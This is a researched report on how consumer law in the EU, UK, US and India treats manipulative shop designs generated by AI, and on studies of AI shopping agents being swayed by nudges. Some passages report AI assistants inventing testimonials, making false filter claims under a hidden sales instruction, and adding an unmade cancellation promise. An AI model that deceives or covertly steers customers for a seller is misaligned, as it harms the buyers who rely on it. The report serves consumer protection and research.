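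Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface, including the purifier shop. It also refers to a new list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. In *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš counts ten such designs among 62 banned practices. The Commission could add designs to the list without the full legislative process.

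According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the list includes pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Dolejš adds interfaces that present refusal as the wrong choice, which would probably cover the newspaper's "No, I don't care what happens in the world" button. Neither author mentions decoys. An authority that objected to Flex would have to use the general ban in Article 10 and would face much the same argument about whether Flex manipulates anyone.

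Stanciuc refers to false low-stock claims, while Dolejš refers more broadly to creating an impression of scarcity. Both descriptions would cover an invented low-stock message, but only Dolejš's would cover a true "Only 3 left" message in a shop that receives 200 more purifiers every Tuesday.

Article 12 would ban advertising that relies on profiling if it uses sensitive data, such as health data, or if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that rely on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable.

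The tailored decoy might not be covered by either article. Article 12 might apply because of the asthma, if showing someone an extra plan counts as advertising. But the software could just as easily pick out customers who seem tired or lonely, and a weary tone at midnight isn't obviously health data. Article 13 doesn't fit well either, because the shop has personalised the comparison but charges the mother the same €18 as everyone else for Plus, the plan it wants her to buy. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that Article 12 doesn't include one.

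Article 26 covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that customers would choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the customer chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy without asking if the customer allowed it, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. Labels did little to protect buyers in the bookshop experiment, so the request for confirmation may help more than the disclosure.

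Article 26 also applies to a retailer's own shopping assistant, but it may not cover the hidden instruction. A shop could probably stay outside the definition by letting its assistant recommend products but not order them. Dolejš notes that an agent remains covered even if the customer approves every purchase, so coverage depends on whether the software can conclude the contract at all. It is also unclear whether a shop that favours its own most profitable plan has a conflict of interest with the merchant, because the shop is the merchant. According to Legal 500, though, the proposal's recitals mention a merchant's product preferences, which suggests that the Commission had such cases in mind. Financial services are exempt, so the rule would not apply to the chatbot that promoted the worse of two index funds.

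### Criticism of the proposal

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the move to a regulation but call the act's name a misnomer because the act would also govern offline practices. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole list of banned practices, not just its digital part. A language model can write a decoy for a printed price list as easily as for a web page, so if the Commission could update only the digital part, the same decoy could fall under different rules online and offline. They leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers who use AI agents or see personalised prices.

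Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, speaks for European Digital Rights, a network of civil rights groups. She supports the list of banned designs but thinks the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from other practices. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for addictive features such as autoplay. The Commission considered turning these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that discredit the law. She also warns that companies could cite the switch to defend designs that are still manipulative.

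The critics disagree about how the proposal treats vulnerability. It would add serious personal circumstances to the directive's list of age, infirmity and credulity, but only those "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that anyone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough, because exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can also change how people respond to sales pressure. Her objection matters more for tailored offers, because software can detect and exploit a bad evening, which few courts would consider grave enough.

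According to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025), Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission in 2025 that existing EU law already addresses these harms. Some law firms agree. Freshfields' *Navigating the EU's Digital Fairness Act* offers clients a tool that matches each practice in the proposal with existing rules that cover it. A&L Goodbody's *Digital Fairness Act* notes that cross-border investigations under the current rules have risen every year.

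Goutbeek replies that companies can spend years in court disputing whether an effect was "material" or a harm "significant", while the design stays online. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive designs, but the law hasn't stopped them from spreading. According to BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, a 2022 Commission study found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps, though this doesn't show that all of those websites and apps broke the law.

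Industry is right that current law is enough to deal with the invented stock message, and a new ban would only make enforcement quicker. The proposal would leave the legal status of the open decoy about as uncertain as it is now. Neither current law nor the proposal has a clear rule for the tailored decoy. The proposal would add the most to current law for assistants that take payments for their recommendations, but only if those assistants can also make purchases.

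### The United Kingdom

In April 2025 the UK replaced its version of the EU directive with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Under the act, a practice is unfair if it misleads people, pressures them or falls short of professional diligence, and is likely to make the average consumer take a different decision. The act also bans some practices outright, including fake reviews and false claims that an offer is available only for a limited time. The results for the four cases are therefore much the same as in the EU. The tailored decoy is slightly easier to challenge because, under the act, people's circumstances can make them vulnerable even if they haven't suffered a grave misfortune.

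Enforcement has changed more than the legal tests. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court to find that a company had broken consumer law. It can now decide this itself and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. In November 2025, it opened its first investigations under the new powers, including one into whether Wayfair's time-limited sales ended when the company claimed. Others concerned whether customers of Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical were paying optional charges by default.

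The CMA's list of online practices includes decoys, but it comes from a discussion paper and is not binding. To take action against Flex, the CMA would still have to meet the act's general test.

In March 2026 the CMA published guidance for businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses should train their agents to follow consumer law, check what the agents do, and fix problems quickly. The purifier shop would therefore be responsible for the assistant's false advice about filters even if the supplier had written the system prompt. The shop should also check whether the act's separate rules on subscriptions have taken effect, because the government has postponed them more than once.

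### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, and only the FTC can enforce it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

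The stock message is plainly deceptive. The open decoy is very hard to challenge, because the prices are true and anyone can choose Basic. It is less clear whether the tailored decoy meets the definition of unfairness. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, but the shop would argue that the mother could have avoided hers by choosing Basic. The FTC could answer that she had no way of knowing the shop had picked Flex for her.

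The closest precedent for the hidden instruction is the FTC's 2020 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The site claimed that its rankings were objective, but the FTC alleged that companies paid for their positions. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The claim of objectivity was central to the case, so the FTC would find it harder to make a similar case against a company whose assistant never claims to be neutral.

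Most recent US cases on interface design concern subscriptions, where the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 gives the FTC more specific rules and allows civil penalties. Before they take payment details, sellers must disclose all material terms. They must also get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. If the purifier plans renew automatically after 12 months, these rules apply to them.

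Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime membership without their consent and made cancelling difficult. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The government sued Adobe in 2024 over a preselected annual plan, alleging that it hid the fee for leaving early in fine print and behind links. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Uber in 2025, alleging that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens. A 2024 rule would have required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis.

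State laws fill some of the gaps. Since November 2025 New York has required a notice beside prices that an algorithm sets using a customer's personal data. The shop would need this notice if its software also adjusted the price of Flex for each visitor, but not if the software only decided who sees the plan. Since February 2026 New York's attorney general has also been able to act against unfair and abusive practices. Abuse includes taking unreasonable advantage of someone who reasonably relies on another party to act in her interests, which could describe an assistant with a hidden sales instruction. California has strict rules on automatic renewals, and its privacy law doesn't recognise consent obtained through dark patterns.

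### India

India's Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns (2023) apply to platforms, sellers and advertisers, and list 13 designs. An invented low-stock message counts as false urgency, and a paid recommendation that looks like impartial advice may be a disguised advertisement. The list doesn't mention decoys, so to cover them an authority would have to read the entry on interface interference broadly. That entry is mainly about highlighting some information and obscuring the rest. In June 2025 the consumer authority told online platforms to audit themselves for dark patterns within three months.

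### Who is liable when the model adds a design

If a model adds a fake review to a shop page without being asked, the shop that publishes the page is usually liable. EU authorities can ban a misleading practice without proving intention or negligence, although many philosophers consider intention necessary for manipulation. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company mistakenly gave a single customer the wrong end date for a billing period, and the Court of Justice treated this as a misleading practice. One false reply from an AI assistant could therefore count as a misleading practice, even if the assistant gave every other customer correct information.

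Companies have had little success blaming the software. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares for bereaved relatives, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay compensation. Utah law explicitly rules out the defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

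An agency that builds the page can be liable along with the shop. The EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone who acts on a trader's behalf. In the US, an advertising agency is liable if it took an active part in preparing a deceptive advertisement and knew or should have known that it was deceptive. An agency that publishes customer reviews for a shoe that nobody has bought yet would have difficulty arguing that it didn't know the reviews were fake.

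The model's provider is the hardest to hold liable. It doesn't sell the product and usually doesn't deal with the shop's customers. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies to providers, but only if the harm is significant. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market from 9 December 2026, but they compensate for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for the cost of unnecessary filters.

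In 2024, the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, the provider of a writing service that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input, on the theory that Rytr gave others the means to deceive. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025 because it found that its complaint had not established a violation. Under its current approach, the FTC is unlikely to use that theory against a provider whose general-purpose model generates a fake review.

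A provider that also runs a shopping assistant for consumers and takes payment for recommendations may itself be a trader. A shop that has to pay a fine or refund can try to recover the money from its agency or provider, but this depends on their contract. Providers' standard terms often make the business customer responsible for checking the output.

### What an authority would have to prove

The evidence an authority needs depends on the practice.

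| Practice | What to establish | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Open decoy | Flex misled buyers and changed their decisions | Prompts, sales forecasts for Flex, results of randomised tests |
| Invented stock message | The number was false when buyers saw it | Warehouse records with times |
| Tailored decoy | The software chose who saw Flex by their weakness, and this changed what they bought | Customer data the software received, logs of each offer, test results by group |
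| Hidden instruction | The assistant gave false advice or concealed a payment | All versions of the system prompt, conversations, contracts with suppliers |

A company's own tests and internal comments can become evidence against it. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, told people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards although many did not qualify. The FTC alleged that the company had compared wordings on its users and knew that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than a more accurate wording. In 2022, Credit Karma agreed to pay $3 million. The FTC also quoted an internal comment calling unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer" in the Amazon case.

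A shop that uses a language model may leave less of this kind of evidence, because no employee has to write a memo about decoys if the prompt asks only for a page that sells more. The test results and the shop's response to them then matter more, but many shops may not keep records of either. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but shopping assistants are not normally in that category.

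Without logs, EU consumer authorities can still test the software, because they have the power to make test purchases under a cover identity. For the tailored decoy, an authority could hold 100 conversations as an anxious parent and 100 as a calm parent with the same needs. Suppose Flex appears in 30 of the anxious parent's conversations and 10 of the calm parent's. That 20-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This would show that the software treats the two kinds of parent differently. To show that Flex changed what anxious parents bought, the authority would still need the shop's sales data or its own experiment.

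Under the current directive, the shop may have to justify "Only 3 left", but it doesn't have to prove that Flex is harmless. Consumer advocates want traders to bear more of the burden of proof. The DSA Observatory, a research project on EU platform law, proposes that traders have to show that their designs don't exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would require businesses to prove their compliance once consumers report possible misconduct.

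## Safeguards and how well they work

A model provider can refuse to help with a manipulative offer, a seller can check the offer before publishing it, and a buyer can get advice before choosing or leave the whole purchase to an AI agent. Researchers have tested this last defence in some detail.

### Rules set by model providers

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, apply to every business that builds on its models, including shops. They forbid using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities, and customers who break the rules can lose access. The policies have no specific rule on marketing, so it is unclear whether the Flex plan, with its true price, would count as manipulation. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the latest changes concern the training of rival models, protections for minors,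 high-stakes uses, national security and companies that pass on access to the models.

OpenAI's privacy rules may protect better against a tailored decoy. They ban profiling people by their personal traits and inferring sensitive attributes, which seems to cover software that detects a mother's anxiety about her child's asthma. But much ordinary ad targeting is also profiling, and the rules don't specify which kinds of profiling OpenAI allows.

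OpenAI has more direct control over products in its own shopping features. Its *Commerce policies* (2026) require merchants there to follow the usage policies and the law, and allow OpenAI to remove a listing for any reason. These rules don't help someone who buys on a merchant's own website.

In April 2025, OpenAI downgraded persuasion and manipulation in the framework it uses to assess severe risks from its models. One AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to test for before release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because models are becoming more persuasive. The researcher's argument is reasonable for shops, because the harm depends on facts about the shop that no test before release could include.

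The same problem limits refusals. A model can refuse to write 50 five-star reviews for a shoe that nobody has bought, because the deception is clear from the request. But most sellers ask for a page that sells more, and honest and dishonest shops word that request the same way. Suppose 5% of 10,000 such requests come from shops that intend to deceive, and a filter refuses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would refuse 450 dishonest requests and 950 honest ones. A provider that refused so many honest customers would soon loosen the filter.

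A rule about the model's output would be easier to apply, because the model wouldn't have to guess the seller's intentions. It could refuse to state any stock figure, review or customer habit that nobody has given it. But models don't always follow written rules. GPT-4o invented testimonials for the shoe shop despite OpenAI's ban on fake reviews. The rule also wouldn't block the Flex plan, because the shop really does offer it at the stated price.

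### What sellers can control

A seller can limit the model to a fixed list of approved sentences. Staff write and check perhaps a dozen for each plan, and the model only picks among them, so a reviewer can read everything a customer might see. But the list doesn't control who sees which sentence. If it includes a true sentence about filters and asthma, the model can still show it only to an anxious mother. Each sentence therefore needs a condition, such as showing the asthma sentence only when a customer asks about asthma.

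Software can also check each claim against the product data and block those the data doesn't support. This works well for stable facts, such as the number of filters or the environmental attributes of products in the coffee and hotel studies. It misses claims about things the database doesn't contain, such as what other customers do, and it has to check changing facts, such as stock levels, each time the page loads.

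Truthful wording can still steer choices. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, asked language models to recommend one of two closely matched products. One description included "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other included the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". GPT-4o favoured the first product until it cost about 22% more. In another test, the price premium GPT-4o accepted ranged from 2% to 8% across twelve truthful versions of one description. The shoppers in these tests were AI models, but truthful framing also influenced people's choices in the coffee and hotel studies.

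Records of prompts and rejected variants help a reviewer see when a seller has tested several messages and kept the strongest. Buecheler and colleagues scored nine sentences that a seller might add to a listing, then measured the strongest one again. Its effect was worth 13 percentage points more of the product's price than the average effect of the nine. A reviewer who saw only that sentence couldn't tell how it had been chosen. Records don't prevent this selection by themselves, though, and sellers have a reason not to keep them, since authorities can use them as evidence.

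A stronger safeguard is to separate recommendations from sales targets. One program chooses a plan based on the customer's needs and the product facts, and never receives profit margins, sponsorship payments or sales goals. A second program then describes that plan. At the purifier shop, the first program could be a simple rule from the manual, recommending Plus to homes with pets or smokers and Basic to everyone else.

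The evidence for withholding sales information from the model is indirect but fairly strong. In the bookshop study, shoppers chose sponsored books far less often when the assistant had no instructions to persuade them. Withholding the information is also safer than telling the model to put customers first, because a model that doesn't know which flight is sponsored can't favour it for that reason. Telling the model to put customers first backfired with GPT-5.1 in the flight-booking study.

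The sales target can still influence what customers buy indirectly. If the shop trains the first program on past purchases, the program will learn to recommend whatever the old page promoted. The second program might also describe Basic so unenthusiastically that customers ask for Plus. Even without a sales target, recommendations can lead customers to spend more, as ordinary ChatGPT's did with clothes.

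A reviewer can test the separation on a copy of the shop's system by swapping the profit margins of Basic and Plus and repeating the same customer requests. If the first program always gives the same answer to the same input, no recommendation should change. If no recommendation changes across 299 randomly chosen requests, the reviewer can be 95% confident that margins affect fewer than 1% of recommendations.

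### Asking a model to repair a page

A seller could ask a model to remove deceptive elements from an existing page. Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, tried this with 26 web designs they had built, 22 deceptive and four fair. They gave GPT-4o the code for each design with the request "Make that less manipulative". They fed each result back with the same request until they had ten successive redesigns, and ran this process five times per design. After studying the model's mistakes, they added 12 rules to the first prompt and ran everything again, for a total of 2,600 redesigns.

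The third round gave the best results. The table covers the deceptive designs, with 110 redesigns per prompt.

| Result after three rounds | Short prompt | Prompt with 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| No real change, or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Page broken, or important facts invented or changed | 16% | 3% |

These results look better than those from the value-based prompts described earlier, but correcting a finished page is a different task from building one. The model usually removed countdown timers and high-demand messages within two rounds. Later rounds improved little and sometimes damaged the page.

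With the short prompt, the model sometimes replaced one trick with another. For example, it removed the guilt-inducing words from a button but greyed out one of the options. It also changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and reversed the meaning of a question so users would do the opposite of what they intended. Even with the 12 rules, it occasionally added that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, a claim that was not on the original page.

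A shop that published this invented promise would deceive its customers, so it needs to check the claims again after the repair. Schäfer and colleagues mainly had in mind a tool in the buyer's browser, similar to an ad blocker. The mistake could be worse there, because a buyer might sign up relying on a promise that the shop never made and doesn't know about.

The 72% is probably too high for new pages because the 12 rules came from mistakes on the same 26 designs. Only one researcher rated the second set of redesigns. The designs covered seven of the 65 patterns in Gray and colleagues' classification, and none was a decoy. Rewriting a page can't add a way to cancel if none exists. A model also can't tell from a page's code whether a low-stock message is true, so it may remove useful warnings along with false ones.

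### Asking a model for advice

Buyers can also consult a general-purpose model before they choose. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no model. A second could click to consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth also had to consult it, but for them the model had instructions to ask questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers.

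The decoy task used an offer much like The Economist's. Everyone could choose an online subscription for $59 or print plus online for $125, and half also saw a print-only subscription for $125. In a second task, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard of a better room that was free. Some had already paid $300 for the hotel and others $30, and neither payment was refundable. In the third, they played a taxi driver choosing a route for the next trip after the usually more reliable route had just gone well or badly.

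The table shows how much each irrelevant detail changed choices, in percentage points. For the decoy, the figure is the drop in the share choosing the online subscription.

| Group | Decoy added | More money already paid | One bad trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10 | 29 | 32 |
| Could consult the model | 18 | 23 | 26 |
| Had to consult the model | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| Had to consult the reflective model | 17 | 24 | 25 |

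Consulting the model made people much less likely to abandon a good route after one bad trip, but it tripled the decoy's effect. The reflective version had no statistically significant effect on any of the three outcomes.

BIT's own trials of the chatbot suggest why. When the decoy was present, the model recognised it and explained that it pushes people toward the $125 bundle. The model then called the bundle the most logical choice based on a direct comparison, which is the comparison the decoy invites. Whether the bundle is worth $66 more than the online subscription depends on how much the buyer wants a printed magazine. In the other two tasks, one option was better regardless of taste.

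Without the decoy, the model sometimes steered people towards the online subscription by treating the expensive bundle as a trick. About 85% of those who had to consult the model chose the online subscription, compared with 78% of those with no model. This suggests that buyers should cross out any dominated option before asking a model for advice, although the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) didn't test that.

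In the group with no model, the cheap plan's share fell 10 points but the bundle's share didn't rise, so those people must have chosen the print-only plan, which was the decoy. That is not an attraction effect. The decoy column therefore measures movement away from the cheap plan, and some people in the other groups may also have switched to the decoy.

The choices were also hypothetical, and many participants left before the end. In the group with no model, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the ordinary model and 65% of those with the reflective one. BIT calculates that if the people who left were as different as possible from those who stayed, some effects could shrink substantially or reverse.

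Any benefit lasted only as long as people had the model. BIT later tested everyone without it, using a similar decoy task about gym classes and a question about a cinema ticket they had already paid for. The groups did not differ significantly.

### Agents that shop for people

An agent can make purchases as well as give advice. In May 2026 Google presented Universal Cart, a shopping hub, along with updates to a protocol that lets agents complete purchases on their own, according to The Capitol Forum. Agents don't get tired and can read every plan's terms. If they also ignored preselected plans and best-seller badges, sellers would have little reason to use those tactics.

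Most of the agents tested so far were easier to influence than people. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 models a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player chooses a basket of prizes whose values are hidden, and gives up points to reveal each value. In some rounds the game offered one basket as a default, and in others it suggested a randomly chosen basket.

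People chose a basket 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default, up from 51% when there was no default. GPT-4o and three other models accepted the default every time. People accepted 25% of random suggestions made after their first choice, while many models accepted between 42% and 77%. The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, didn't differ significantly from people on either measure, though this is a modest achievement because people accept defaults so often.

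Test scores can hide a model's tendency to accept defaults automatically. The game used a rule that usually chose a good basket as the default, so models with this tendency earned about as many points as people did. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that the agent chooses well. In a real shop, the seller sets the default and may choose its most profitable plan.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* used product pages instead of a game. Agents chose between two products, and one page sometimes had an added line, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. The table shows by how many percentage points such a line raised the chance that agents chose the product.

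| Who chose | Ordinary pairs of products | Pairs with the same price and rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |

The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 largely ignored the added line when one product had a better price or rating, but often followed it when the products were otherwise equal. Following it is sometimes sensible, because the lines included real advantages such as a free second item. But a seller can match a rival's price and then win the sale with a claim the agent doesn't check.

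These models also relied heavily on customer ratings. A higher rating made o3 about 78 percentage points more likely to choose a product, compared with 5 points for people. Fake reviews could therefore sway agents much more than human shoppers. The comparison is rough because only 30 people took part.

### What more reasoning changes

Users and developers can often set how much a model reasons before it acts. In the basket game, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time at its lowest setting. At the medium setting it accepted the default less often than people did, but each decision cost about 100 times as much as at the lowest setting. Even the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much. Model prices keep falling, but a company that makes millions of cheap purchases will still be tempted to use less reasoning.

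More reasoning doesn't protect against every nudge. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six recent models, in a simulated grocery shop. The agents chose between two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product, labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction, or did neither. The researchers varied which product was nudged, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick that product about half the time.

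| Nudge | Chose the nudged product without reasoning | With high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened that of the satisfaction label, though models differed widely. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer had any visible effect. GPT-5.4-mini chose the product with the satisfaction label 99% of the time with high reasoning, up from 91%.

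A likely explanation is that a preselected box contains no information about quality, so an agent that thinks about it can ignore it. A satisfaction label looks like evidence, and an agent that thinks longer may find more reasons to use it. Following the label can be reasonable when the shop provides little other information. But the label may be false, and to find out, the agent would have to check the claim somewhere else rather than think longer about the page.

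Buecheler and colleagues measured how much different claims are worth to a seller. They raised the price of the product with the claim until a model chose it only half the time, and took the extra price as the claim's value. For GPT-4o, a claim to be the top seller with over 100,000 customers was worth 21.4% of the price, or about $28 on headphones that cost $130. An expert recommendation was worth 19.8%, and "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%.

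At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the low-stock message 95% of the time. An ordinary test would have rated this as a strong effect, but the price test showed that a small discount on the rival product would cancel it. The discount needed to cancel a message varied considerably between models. With Claude Sonnet, an expert recommendation was worth only a 1.6% discount, mainly because the model reacts so strongly to price. A seller's best wording for one agent may therefore have little effect on another.

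Decoys also affect agents that operate web pages. Halimeh and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kevin Bösch, a member of their team, in which decoys shifted the agents' product choices.

Clear instructions from the buyer are an easy defence. In the 17-model study, telling agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the added lines. But the agents treated such statements almost as absolute rules, so a buyer who mentions only a tight budget may get the cheapest product even if a slightly more expensive one is much better. Giving the agent several concrete requirements, such as two filters a year and a maximum total cost over 12 months, is safer.

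Sellers can also adapt their pages to AI agents in ways that buyers won't notice. *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, by Frey and Ethayarajh, defines mecha-nudges as changes that influence AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people, and presents a way to measure them in product listings. A reviewer who reads the page only from a human customer's perspective could miss such changes, so the review should also send agents to the page and compare what they choose with and without each claim.

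Halimeh and colleagues propose that agents recheck important purchases against the user's stated criteria before paying, and that companies log agents' choices to notice when a changed page starts to influence those choices. They also suggest that shops tag preselected options and popularity badges in the page's code so that agents can discount them. They did not test any of these proposals in their experiment. The tags would also depend on honest sellers, since a shop that uses a badge to steer agents has little reason to label it.
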